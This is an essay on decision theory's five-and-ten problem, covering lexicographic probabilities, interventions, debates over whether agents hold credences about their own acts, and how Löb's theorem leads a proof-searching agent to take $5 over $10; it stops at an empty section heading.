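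Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, give the agent a ranked list of probability distributions instead of one. The agent compares two acts by their expected utility under the first distribution, and looks at the second only to break a tie. They call the list a lexicographic probability system because the comparison works like alphabetical order.

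In their example, a die has probability 1/6 of landing on each of its six faces at the first level, and probability 1/12 of landing on each of its twelve edges at the second. One bet pays $1 if the die lands on face 2 or on any edge. Another pays a prize if it lands on face 1. If the prize is even a fraction of a cent more than $1, the bet on face 1 is better. If it is exactly $1, the bets tie at the first level, and the bet on face 2 is better because it also pays on the edges. The second level therefore matters only when the bets tie at the first.

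When the agent supposes something that has probability zero at the first level, it moves down until it reaches a level where the probability is positive. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern 2018) describes the levels as hypotheses about how the world works. When the agent has to discard one hypothesis, it turns to the next. Pruss could have a first level at which he leaves the coin fair, and a second at which he loads it and heads has probability 1/4. Given loading, he uses the second level and gets $2.

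Infinitesimals are another way to do this. Let P(load) be ε, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. Then P(heads and load) is ε/4, and the ratio formula gives P(heads | load) = 1/4 exactly. Halpern proves that when there are finitely many possibilities, infinitesimal and lexicographic probabilities can represent the same preferences. Popper functions correspond one-to-one to lexicographic systems whose levels don't overlap. The approaches are not equivalent when there are infinitely many possibilities, but the problem of the two bills needs only finitely many. Here they are different notations for much the same beliefs, and all of them allow the agent to be wrong about the ten.

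Popper functions and lexicographic systems differ on contradictions. In the die example, landing on a corner has probability zero at both levels, but Blume and colleagues can fix this by adding a third level for corners. Adding levels can't help with a contradiction, because it is true in no possibility and so has probability zero at every level. Its probability can't be infinitesimal either. Halpern's definitions leave probabilities conditional on a contradiction undefined. With a Popper function, the agent is certain of every consequence of a contradictory action, while with a lexicographic system it has no opinion about any of them.

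### Smaller and smaller mistakes

The game theorist Reinhard Selten had a related idea in the 1970s. In Econlib's account, each player thinks there is a small probability that someone's hand will tremble, causing a wrong move. Selten was interested in strategies that still make sense when such mistakes are possible but very rare.

Suppose an agent loads Pruss's coin by mistake with probability ε. Loading is worth $2 whether ε is one in a hundred or one in a billion. We could then say that loading is also worth $2 to the perfectly rational agent, because $2 is the limit as ε goes to zero. Pruss suspects that taking a limit would also work for Good's theorem, although he would rather not need to.

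One problem is that the answer can depend on which mistakes we imagine. Makinson raises the same problem for the random point on the equator. If you approximate the equator by thinner and thinner bands, each the same width all the way around, the probability that the point is in the west is one half. If the bands are wider in the west, it is more than one half. Similarly, suppose that when an agent loads the coin by mistake, it botches a fraction r of the attempts, leaving a coin that always lands tails. Loading the coin is then worth $2 − r however rare the mistakes become, so the limit could be anything from $1 to $2, depending on r.

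This does no harm in the coin example, because the fair coin is worth $3. But if an agent takes the $10 only when it is about to drop the money down a drain, taking the $10 is worth $0 in the limit, and taking the $5 looks best. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises a similar worry about an agent that acts well only when cosmic rays hit it.

The agent also has to allow for its own mistakes, which game theorists don't always require. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player allows for the other players' mistakes but not their own. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find some of the resulting play odd. They question why a player who could make mistakes would risk making one later instead of securing the best payoff now. Pruss's agent is also confident that it won't make a mistake, which is why its probability of loading the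 coin is zero.

Unlike the other methods so far, taking a limit gives an answer even when the action is logically impossible. If we add a random slip to the program that returns 5, so that it returns 10 once in every thousand runs, the new program can take the ten, and it gets $10 when it does. The value of the ten stays at $10 however rare we make the slips. No step involves a contradiction, because every program in the sequence is different from the original. But for the same reason, we have only found what the ten is worth to other programs. That is good enough if the world treats the original program the same way as the versions that occasionally slip.

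### Forcing the choice

Causal decision theory replaces P(O|A) with the probability that O would result if the agent did A. Pruss says that this doesn't help by itself, and for one common version it is easy to see why. The agent considers several hypotheses K about what its actions would cause, and calculates

V(A) = Σ P(K) × P(O|A and K) × U(O and A),

where the sum now runs over the hypotheses as well as the outcomes. This still contains a probability conditional on A. If P(A) is zero, so is P(A and K), and we are back to 0/0.

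Judea Pearl's version avoids the division. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, you draw a diagram of what causes what, with the agent's action as one node. To evaluate an action, you cut the links between this node and its causes, set the node to that action, and work out the effects. In Pruss's example, his deliberation causes his choice, which determines whether the coin is loaded and so affects the toss. You cut the link from deliberation to choice, set the choice to "load", and get a 1/4 chance of heads. This calculation doesn't use P(load), so it doesn't matter that P(load) is zero.

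Another reader suggested using the probability of "if he loaded the coin, it would land heads". Pruss objected that there would then have to be a fact about how a toss that never happens would have turned out. The reader disagreed, because "it would land heads" and "it would land tails" could each have a probability of 1/2 for the fair coin, and probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 for the loaded coin. But the reader admitted that a general way of assigning these probabilities would be better.

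One of Soares and Fallenstein's two main complaints about interventions is that a detailed description of the world would contain many transistors, with no single node for the agent's action. We can pretend that the action is a single node, but then we may miss things that matter. For example, some actions need more computation and might make the agent overheat.

The other complaint is about an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the copy cooperates with probability p. Intervening on the agent's action doesn't change p, so defecting is worth 2p + 1 and cooperating only 2p. But this calculation includes cases in which two copies of the same deterministic program do different things, which is impossible. Many decision theorists would defect anyway, because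 the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should cooperate, because the only possible results are 2 for both and 1 for both.

### A one-cent bonus

In a comment under his post, Pruss argues that interventions have the same basic problem as the other methods. If a perfectly rational agent can't do anything irrational, then setting its choice to "load" means "forcing a variable to a value it can't have". He asks what happens if the agent also gets a one-cent bonus for being perfectly rational by nature.

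The fair coin is now worth $3.01. The loaded coin could be worth either $2.01 or $2.00. The agent's nature guarantees the one-cent bonus whatever it does, which suggests $2.01. But an agent that chooses the lower payoff isn't perfectly rational, which suggests $2.00.

With an intervention, the answer depends on the causal diagram. If the agent's nature comes before its choice, cutting the link between them doesn't change its nature, and the agent keeps the cent. If a judge looks at the choice and then decides whether to pay, the agent loses the cent. An intervention still improves on a Popper function, which would make it certain both that the agent keeps the cent and that it doesn't. Cutting the link removes the assumption that made loading impossible, so the rest of the model is consistent.

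But it isn't clear that there was a causal link to cut. A switch causes a lamp to light, and we can imagine the switch being on while someone forces the lamp to stay off. Choosing well, however, is part of what it means to be perfectly rational, so we can't keep an agent perfectly rational by nature and also have it choose badly. Another of Pruss's readers replied that the diagram is only a model, and that every path through it is hypothetical until the agent decides. That may justify using a diagram, but it doesn't show which one to use.

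One cent isn't enough to change the decision here, but Pruss also suggests a $10 bonus for an agent that is not perfectly rational by nature. If we hold the agent's nature fixed, the fair coin is worth $3 and the loaded one $2, as before. If loading the coin would show that the agent isn't perfectly rational, loading is worth $12. Loading is then the better choice, so a perfectly rational agent would load the coin. But then the agent is perfectly rational and gets only $2.

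Taking a limit doesn't help us value these options either. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes gets the $10 however rare its mistakes are, so its options are worth $13 and $12, and these values stay the same in the limit as mistakes become rarer. That agent would be right to leave the coin fair, but a perfectly rational agent that did so would get $3.

The logically omniscient program is in a similar position. We can draw a diagram in which its choice determines which bill it gets, set the choice to "ten", and correctly find that taking the ten is worth $10. But the program is still certain that A() = 5, so it has to leave that fact out of the diagram. This is harmless if only the bills depend on its choice. If there is a copy of the program, or someone who has read its code is paying bonuses, the program has to decide whether the copy's choice or the bonuses change along with its own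 choice, and the rule for interventions doesn't settle that.

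## Should a deliberating agent assign probabilities to its own actions?

An agent that gives no probability at all to taking the ten can't give it probability zero. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think a rational agent should treat all its current options this way, for reasons unrelated to programs or arithmetic. In their view, while you decide which bill to take, you can have opinions about whether the bills are genuine and which one your brother would take, and you can be sure that you will take one or the other. But you should have no opinion about which one you will take, not even that the chances are equal. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Philosophers call the probabilities an agent assigns to its own current options act credences.

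If Spohn and Levi are right, the division by zero never occurs. To compare the bills, the agent needs only the probability of each outcome given each action, which it could take from a Popper function, for example. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says that his thesis is compatible only with versions of expected utility theory that work this way. He rejects Jeffrey's version, which assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as it does to everything else.

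### Betting on yourself

Levi starts from a common way of measuring belief. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.7. Now suppose someone offers our agent a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the ten, at a price of p dollars. The agent has four options:

| | With the ticket | Without the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ten | $11 − p | $10 |
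| Take the five | $5 − p | $5 |

Whenever the ticket costs less than $1, the agent does best to buy it and take the ten. It would therefore pay anything up to $1, so its probability of taking the ten comes out as 1. A ticket that pays $1 for taking the five is worthless to it, because $6 − p is less than $10 at any price p, so its probability of taking the five is 0. These probabilities come out the same however undecided the agent was before the offer.

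Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, quotes a related argument from Spohn, which is easiest to see with larger sums. Suppose the agent can pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if it takes the five. It should accept, because it can then take the five and end up with $15. Someone who paid $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would have to be at least 90 per cent sure of rain. But the agent should refuse to pay one cent for a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the five, because buying the ticket and taking the five would leave it with $5.99 instead of $10. It now seems to be less than 1 per cent sure that it will take the five. Whatever the odds, the agent should buy a ticket only if the profit is more than $5, the difference between the bills. Spohn concludes that the agent's bets reveal no probability because it has none.

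Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because worrying about it would keep him awake, so the bet changes the confidence it was supposed to measure. A ticket on the five does this even more directly, since it pays the agent to take the five.

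Rabinowicz adds that the argument proves too much. Suppose the agent will face the two bills next Tuesday and hasn't started thinking about them. Levi has no objection to its predicting what it will do then. But if it buys the $90 ticket today, it will take the five on Tuesday, so the odds it accepts are no guide to its beliefs about Tuesday either. The trouble therefore seems to lie with the bets and not with deliberation. (Herrmann thinks this is too quick, because an agent that is considering such a ticket is already deliberating about Tuesday.)

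James Joyce, another defender of act credences, replies differently. According to Herrmann, he accepts that the agent is certain of its action once it has decided. The tickets show that certainty, but we can't infer from them what the agent believed while it was still comparing the bills.

Levi concedes that his argument depends on the assumption that probabilities are fair betting rates. He says he always meant it to, although he hadn't said so in earlier versions. Without that assumption, an agent can have act credences without contradicting itself, but they would just be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

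### Do act credences have a use?

Spohn also thinks act credences are useless. The ten is worth $10 to the agent whether it thinks its chance of taking it is 10 per cent or 90 per cent. In Jeffrey's theory, the probability of an action appears in the formula for the action's value, but Herrmann calls this role "fairly underwhelming", because changing the probability doesn't normally change the value. However, a probability of zero leaves the action's value undefined.

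Rabinowicz objected that uselessness doesn't justify banning act credences, and that Spohn would have to show they do harm. The five-and-ten problem may be better evidence of harm than anything Spohn offered, since an act credence of zero prevents the agent from comparing the bills.

But act credences are useful when your choice tells you something about what it will cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from Andy Egan. You are aiming a gun at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10 to you, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people in your position have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss. Of the people with the lesion, 70 per cent shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it.

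Before you think about what you are likely to do, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than not shooting. But three quarters of people who shoot have the lesion, so if you become sure that you will shoot, shooting is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. Joyce says you shouldn't act on the 4, because it depends on your thinking that you probably won't shoot. An agent with no credences about its own acts can't take that dependence into account.

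Levi might reply that this isn't a proper decision problem. He says the same of Newcomb's problem, in which a demon has predicted the agent's choice, because stating the problem requires probabilities for the agent's own options. Having to reject such problems seems a serious drawback of the thesis. People learn things about themselves from what they are inclined to do, and it would be odd if they had to ignore this information whenever they made a decision.

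Joyce models deliberation with a procedure from Brian Skyrms, which we can also apply to the two bills. The agent starts with a probability for each action. At every step, it multiplies each action's probability by that action's value and divides by the average value of its actions, weighted by their current probabilities. If it starts at 1/2 for each bill, the average is $7.50, and the probability of taking the ten rises to 1/2 × 10/7.5 = 2/3, then to 4/5 and 8/9. The odds in favour of the ten double at every step, so after ten steps the probability of taking the five is 1/1025. This probability never reaches zero, and the agent can keep comparing the bills indefinitely.

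However, the procedure takes the values of the bills as given. An agent that thought the ten was worth $1 would become steadily more confident of taking the five. The procedure also suits an agent that makes up its mind gradually. Herrmann points out that Skyrms didn't intend his deliberators to be ideal Bayesian agents, and a logically omniscient agent would know the procedure's outcome before starting.

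### Certain not to take the five

Levi's other argument is about what it means to have a choice. Applied to an agent that prefers the ten, it goes like this:

1. A rational agent with act credences is certain that it will choose rationally.
2. So it is certain that it will take the ten.
3. If an agent is certain that it won't do something, doing it isn't one of the agent's options.
4. So taking the ten is the agent's only option.

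The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, so rules of rational choice, which are supposed to separate good options from bad ones, have no bad ones left to exclude. Levi thinks the rules must sometimes exclude something, so he gives up act credences. He admits that one can consistently keep act credences and accept that the rules never exclude anything.

Pruss's perfectly rational agent had a similar difficulty, in that it couldn't say what loading the coin was worth. Levi's conclusion is more drastic, because loading the coin isn't even an option for his agent.

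The argument doesn't require the agent to believe that it is rational. Herrmann reports that Frederic Schick generalized it in 1979 to an agent that knows how it will choose, whatever its decision rule. A program that knows its own code is such an agent.

The argument also doesn't depend on treating probability zero as impossibility. For Levi, an action with probability zero can still be a serious possibility, just as the dart could land on 1/4. An agent can rule out an option only if it is absolutely certain that it won't take it. Levi thinks the betting argument establishes this certainty because the fair price of the ticket is exactly $1, not an infinitesimal amount less. For a program that returns 5, the grounds for certainty are even stronger, because there is a proof that it doesn't return 10.

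Hájek has several objections. Rational agents needn't be sure that they are rational. Even if they are sure they will choose rationally, they may not have worked out which choice that is. And someone who is certain to choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. Only the last objection applies to the logically omniscient program, because it already knows how it will choose. Hájek also considers whether Levi has in mind an ideal agent that sees at once which options are best. He says such an agent wouldn't deliberate, so the slogan ought to be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

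Joyce develops the point about ability by distinguishing two reasons an agent might be certain that it won't take the ten. The ten might be glued to the table, in which case the agent has no reason to think any further about taking it. But if the agent is certain only because it has decided on the five, it can change its mind, and it would then have different evidence about what it was going to do. On this view, an action is available if deciding on it would bring it about, even if the agent is sure that it won't decide on it.

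Joyce's account describes a person well, but it is less clear that it describes a program. Arithmetic determines a program's decision just as it determines its action. When we ask what would happen if the program decided on the ten, we are again supposing something that has probability zero and contradicts PA. Joyce's account explains how the action depends on the decision, but not how to suppose a different decision.

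### Leaving a blank

Levi recommends that the agent have no opinion about its action, but Hájek argues that one missing probability leads to many others. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying. Similarly, the agent with the two bills can't have a probability for ending up with $10.

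Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are common and harmless. In their example, a detective called Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking about it. It would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent sure now, and nobody knows yet what her new probability will be. Liu and Price regard deliberation as a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do, so they expect a similar gap while an agent is deliberating.

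Liu and Price admit that Marple could be described differently, perhaps as keeping her old probability but marking it as under review. If that counts as having a credence, the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction is trivially false. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2018), they argue that their disagreement with Joyce is also largely about words. Joyce agrees that a deliberating agent has no act credences in Ramsey's sense, and the remaining question is whether an intention counts as a kind of belief. Price has also suggested that a deliberating agent might have act credences that play no part in guiding its decision. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, since the agent would still have act credences.

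This may well settle the question for people, who need time to think. But the gap exists only because updating takes time, so a logically omniscient agent, which updates instantly, doesn't have one.

An agent that knows its own program would also find the gap hard to maintain. Its other beliefs already settle what it will do, so leaving the entry blank doesn't make the answer any less clear. To be really without an opinion, it would also have to give up its opinions about its code, its input or some part of arithmetic. Alexei, who plays his video game from the outside, can easily leave his own choices out of his picture of the game. Emmy can't do this without also leaving out much of what she knows about her surroundings. (A designer could stop her from predicting herself by having her do whatever she proves she won't do, but this changes how she acts, whereas Levi's thesis is about what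 she should believe.)

### Deciding as a part of nature

Herrmann's dissertation is about agents who regard themselves as part of the natural world but also as making decisions. He sets two conditions for a theory of such agents. Richness requires the agent's model of the world to include everything she reasons about, including herself. Austerity requires the model to contain only what she thinks might really happen. In his view, Spohn and Levi violate richness by leaving the agent's choice out of the model, and Joyce and Hájek violate austerity by giving her the ability to do things she is certain she won't do.

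Herrmann instead defines control in terms of the agent's probabilities. Roughly, an agent regards a set of alternatives as under its control if learning that one of them is more desirable makes it more likely to do that one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the ten-dollar bill is a worthless forgery, and the agent is about to find out. It expects to take the ten if the bill is genuine and the five if it isn't, so for now it gives probability 0.9 to taking the ten and 0.1 to taking the five. On Herrmann's account, these probabilities do have a use, because the way they respond to what the agent learns makes the two actions its options.

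Herrmann agrees with Levi that once the agent has learned everything relevant, it is certain of what it will do and has no other options. There is never a moment of choice at which it could have done otherwise. Levi distinguishes rational agents, who choose, from rational automata, which can predict what they will do. Herrmann accepts that we may be automata in this sense, and thinks having been able to deliberate is enough.

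This view is consistent, but it doesn't help with the original problem. In the five-and-ten problem the bills are certainly genuine and the agent has nothing to find out, so it starts in the state that Herrmann's deliberation ends in. He also uses Jeffrey's theory, so an agent that is certain to take the five still can't value the ten. We want to say that it should have taken the ten. Herrmann interprets such remarks as advice about similar future choices, which is reasonable when there will be more bills, but leaves us nothing to say about an agent that chooses only once.

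### Beliefs that match what happens

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, approaches the question from the point of view of a designer who uses decision problems to test decision procedures. The problem gives a procedure beliefs about its situation and a set of actions, and the designer sees how well it does. Demski thinks that for the test to be fair, the beliefs should match what actually happens. He calls a problem that meets this condition calibrated.

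In a well-known puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. An agent that knows it follows the theory therefore knows that it will smoke, and can't also believe that the statistics about other people apply to it. If we insist that it believes they do, we are giving it false information about itself, and it would be unfair to blame it for the result.

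A calibrated agent that never takes the $10 must assign zero probability to taking it, and evidential decision theory then can't calculate the expected value of doing so. Demski regards this as a real defect of that version of the theory, because an agent might start with beliefs that rule out a good action for no reason and never be able to correct them.

David Lewis would not have accepted the requirement. He wanted decision theory to give good advice even to agents with imperfect knowledge of themselves, and an agent that doesn't know which bill it will take can still easily compare the bills. Demski replies that a designer wouldn't introduce such a flaw on purpose, but he grants that calibration is an idealisation, since real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances.

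A procedure can be well calibrated whether it makes the right choice or the wrong one, though. Its beliefs match what happens if it is certain it will take the $5 and does, or if it is certain it will take the $10 and does. The designer can still see that taking the $10 is better, because she can put different procedures into the same problem, much as Alexei can consider pressing different buttons. In Demski's set-up, a procedure can also return any available action, even one to which it assigns probability zero. If it is certain it will take the $5 but takes the $10, its prediction is wrong, but it gets $5 more than if the prediction had been right.

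## How does a proof-searching agent end up taking five dollars instead of ten?

An agent that is certain it will take the $5, and does take it, has a correct belief about itself. Logicians have worked out one way that a program designed to get the most money can end up in this position, if it chooses by searching for proofs about what its actions lead to.

### Where the problem came from

The problem grew out of attempts to explain how a deterministic machine can make free choices, including Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher described a simulated world where an agent gets some fruit if it moves one way and falls off a cliff if it moves the other. The world's program settles in advance which way the agent goes. Drescher argued that the agent should still work out what would happen if it went towards the cliff, because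 that is its reason for not going there. He had no formal theory of what "would happen" means. Theorists in early online discussions also credited him with warning that an agent that supposes it will pick some option must not infer that the option was the best one. The informal argument for taking the $5, in which the agent trusts its own good judgement over arithmetic, makes this inference.

Vladimir Slepnev turned the idea into a program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). His agent can read its own code and the code of its world. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u", where u is a utility. It then returns the action from the proved statement with the largest u. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1,000,000 only if the agent's program takes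 only the second box. There are short proofs that taking only the second box leads to $1,000,000 and that taking both leads to $1,000, so the agent takes only the second box.

Benson-Tilsen explains that theorists were interested in agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, which an agent can do only if it reasons about its own output. This is why they didn't settle for the simpler method of replacing the agent in the world's code with a fixed action and seeing what the world returns. This work belongs to updateless decision theory (UDT), which the programmer Wei Dai proposed for situations where the world responds to the agent's decision procedure as well as its physical acts.

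Slepnev knew that most of the statements his agent proves have false "if" clauses, but he argued that this was safe. If the agent could derive a contradiction from some action, it could also prove that the action leads to an enormous utility. It would then take the action, so the "if" clause would be true and arithmetic would be inconsistent. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) concluded that the agent can treat actions it doesn't take as consistent possible worlds, even though they aren't.

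This argument shows that a rejected action can't look better than it is, but it might still look worse, as one reader of Slepnev's post noticed. Suppose the agent proves that action 1 leads to 5 and action 2 leads to 1,000. It takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but nothing guarantees that action 1 would have led to 5 in the ordinary sense. The reader didn't think this would harm Slepnev's agent, but described a related agent that it would harm. That agent gets its probabilities from a subroutine, which assigns 99 per cent probability to action 1 leading to 1 and action 2 leading to 5. Action 1 actually pays 1,000. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both conditionals turn out to be true.

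Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that valid proofs could mislead an agent in the same way. Slepnev built an example in March 2012, and *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explained which kinds of agent are vulnerable. Demski and Garrabrant later gave the easiest version to follow.

### Two short programs

The version has one program for the agent, A, and one for its universe, U. In outline:

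```
A():  search for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
      if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives the amount it chooses. It spends a fixed time searching for a proof that taking the $5 is better. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Since the $5 isn't better, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

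If the search is long enough, the agent always finds a proof that the $5 is better and takes it. The argument so far also allows a second outcome, in which no such proof exists and the agent takes the $10, but Löb's theorem rules this out.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It concerns statements of the form "if PA proves P, then P", where P is any statement of arithmetic. These look like statements that PA ought to be able to prove, since they say only that its proofs can be trusted. According to the theorem, PA can prove such a statement only when it can also prove P itself:

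If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then "if P is provable, then P" amounts to "PA doesn't prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can't prove this unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves 0 = 1 along with everything else. The general case follows from Gödel's theorem too:

1. Suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P".
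2. Add "not P" to PA as a new axiom. The larger system can then prove "P is not provable in PA".
3. If PA can't prove P, adding "not P" doesn't create a contradiction, and if it can, adding "not P" does. So "P is not provable in PA" means the same as "the larger system is consistent".
4. The larger system therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent.
5. So "not P" contradicts the axioms of PA, which means that PA proves P.

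The theorem lets you assume that P is provable while you are trying to prove P. This rarely helps in ordinary mathematics. If you are trying to prove something about prime numbers, assuming that a proof exists gets you no closer, because in PA you generally can't infer that a statement is true from the assumption that it is provable. But the assumption can help when the statement is about an agent that acts on proofs, because a proof of the statement can change what the agent does and so make the statement true.

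### The derivation

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". In symbols, P is

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0),

where the arrows are material conditionals. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of P. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe returns 5 when the agent does, so the first half of P is true.
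4. The agent returns 5, so it doesn't return 10. The second half of P has a false "if" clause, which makes it true.
5. Both halves are true, so P is true. We have shown that if P is provable, then P.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs and the definition of a proof. PA can express all of this, so PA proves "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

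The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 leads to $0, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They admit that the reasoning sounds circular, but it is logically correct.

None of the steps depends on the agent choosing well or wanting money. One reader discussing the problem objected that "I'm a money-optimizer" isn't a mathematical statement, and that an agent could find out whether it was true by watching what it does. This is a reasonable reply to the informal argument for the $5, which uses that premise, but the formal derivation needs only the two programs.

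The online post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* simplifies the argument. Suppose an agent must choose between drinking coffee, worth 1, and killing itself, worth −100. It follows the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I will do it; otherwise I will drink coffee". A proof that it will kill itself would make it do so. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the agent dies. The rule is bad because a proof that you will do something isn't a reason to do it. The agent with the two bills effectively follows the same rule, because it can turn a proof that it takes the $5 into a proof of P in a couple of steps.

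### Nothing false

The agent's proofs contain no logical mistake. They are proofs in PA, which is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" is true as a material conditional because the agent doesn't take the ten.

The agent can easily prove that taking the ten leads to $10, because this follows directly from the universe's program. But its instructions are to take the $5 if it finds any proof with x > y, and no proof of anything else can override that. One reader of the post about the coffee mistakenly thought that the agent must be ignoring the $10 on offer.

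The mistake is in the program's design, which treats "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" as information about what the agent would get by taking the ten.

The spurious proof also has to give the correct payoff for the action the agent takes, which limits how badly the agent can do. If taking the five paid nothing, a spurious proof would need x to be 0 and y to be less than 0. The agent considers only payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, so it would find no such proof and would take the ten.

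### A search that has to stop

Step 2 has a gap. The agent searches for a limited time, so it could miss a proof that is too long. "P is provable" then doesn't imply that the agent finds a proof, so Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply.

Versions of the theorem for proofs of limited length close the gap. Suppose the agent checks every proof of up to n symbols. PA can then prove "if P has a proof of at most n symbols, then P", by the same reasoning as before. We want to show that P has a proof that short, at least when n is large.

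Choose a limit m, somewhat smaller than n, and let S be a sentence that refers to itself:

S: "If S has a proof of at most m symbols, then P."

Gödel's methods allow us to write sentences like this in PA. Now:

1. Suppose that S has a proof of at most m symbols.
2. PA can check that proof, symbol by symbol, and so prove "S has a proof of at most m symbols".
3. PA also proves S, by supposition. Together these give a proof of P.
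4. The proof of P is longer than m symbols, because it includes the checking. But if m is enough smaller than n, it is still within the agent's limit.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P, takes the $5 and makes P true.

So if S has a proof of at most m symbols, then P. This is what S states, so we have proved S.

It remains to show that this proof of S has at most m symbols. The proof refers to proofs of m symbols without writing one out, and to the agent's search without carrying it out. It only has to describe the two limits, and a limit of a billion takes only ten digits to write. As the limits grow, the length of the proof grows roughly in line with their number of digits, or some modest power of it, so the proof is eventually shorter than m symbols. Steps 2 and 3 then imply that P has a proof of at most n symbols, and the agent finds it.

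An agent with a very small limit would take the $10, because the spurious proof wouldn't fit within it. An agent with a larger limit finds the spurious proof and takes the $5, and increasing the limit further doesn't help.

PA can also prove what the agent returns by checking a record of its run, but that record includes the entire search, so this proof is too long for the agent to find while it is still searching. The argument using S is shorter because it lets the agent predict its action without first simulating itself.

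We may not be able to watch this happen on a real computer. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a machine that checked them one by one would probably never reach the spurious one. One participant in the discussion of the coffee example suggested checking the first 10^(10^100) candidates, which is far more than any computer could check.

### Can the agent prove what it will do when it finds a proof?

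An online post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, questions whether PA can prove that the agent would act on a proof of P. The agent might first find another proof that favours the $10, stop searching and take the $10, so P could be provable without the agent ever taking the $5. To rule this out, the agent would need to prove that no such proof comes first. The obvious way is to show that nothing provable has a shorter disproof, but that would require PA to prove its own consistency.

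One fix discussed in the post is to have the agent look only for a proof of P. The argument then works, but the result is less interesting. According to the post, such an agent either takes the $5 or searches forever, so it was never going to take the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is different from both of these. Of the nine combinations of x and y, three have x > y:

| x, the value of the five | y, the value of the ten |
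|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 |

A proof of any of these makes the agent take the $5, while proofs of the other six have no effect. The agent will find a proof that taking the five leads to $5 and taking the ten leads to $10, but it then keeps searching. So if P has a proof within the search's time limit, the agent returns 5, regardless of what else it finds or in what order. PA can prove this from the agent's code without assuming its own consistency. If the search failed, the agent would take the $10.

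The objection therefore fails for this program, though it holds for one that stops at the first proof it finds about the two bills, whichever bill the proof supports taking.

### Is the example rigged?

The agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant say that they "slightly cheated" in setting up the example this way. If the agent instead needed a proof to take the $10 and took the $5 by default, it would take the $10.

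However, Fallenstein gives a good reason to take agents with a default seriously. Realistic agents usually can't find the best possible action, let alone prove that it is the best. A sensible alternative is to give the agent an acceptable fallback and have it deviate only if it can prove that another action is better. Fallenstein calls such an agent a meliorizer. When its fallback is to take the $10, it can find a spurious proof that doing so leads to $1, and take the $5 instead, which is worse than the action its designer had already chosen.

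Fallenstein compares this with an agent that aims only for a good enough outcome. Suppose it takes an action when it can prove that the action leads to at least $7. To take the $5, it would have to prove "if I take the five, I get at least $7". But it would then take the five and get only $5, making the statement false, so a sound system can't prove it. The agent avoids the problem because it acts on a proof about the action it takes, without having to compare that action with one it doesn't take. However, someone has to choose the threshold, and an agent with a threshold of $4 could take either bill.

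Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent with no default. It looks for a proof of both bills' payoffs and takes whichever bill the first such proof favours. If it starts with the shortest proofs, it takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that taking each bill yields its face value. This agent treats the bills equally, but its choice depends on which proof it finds first.

### The order of the search

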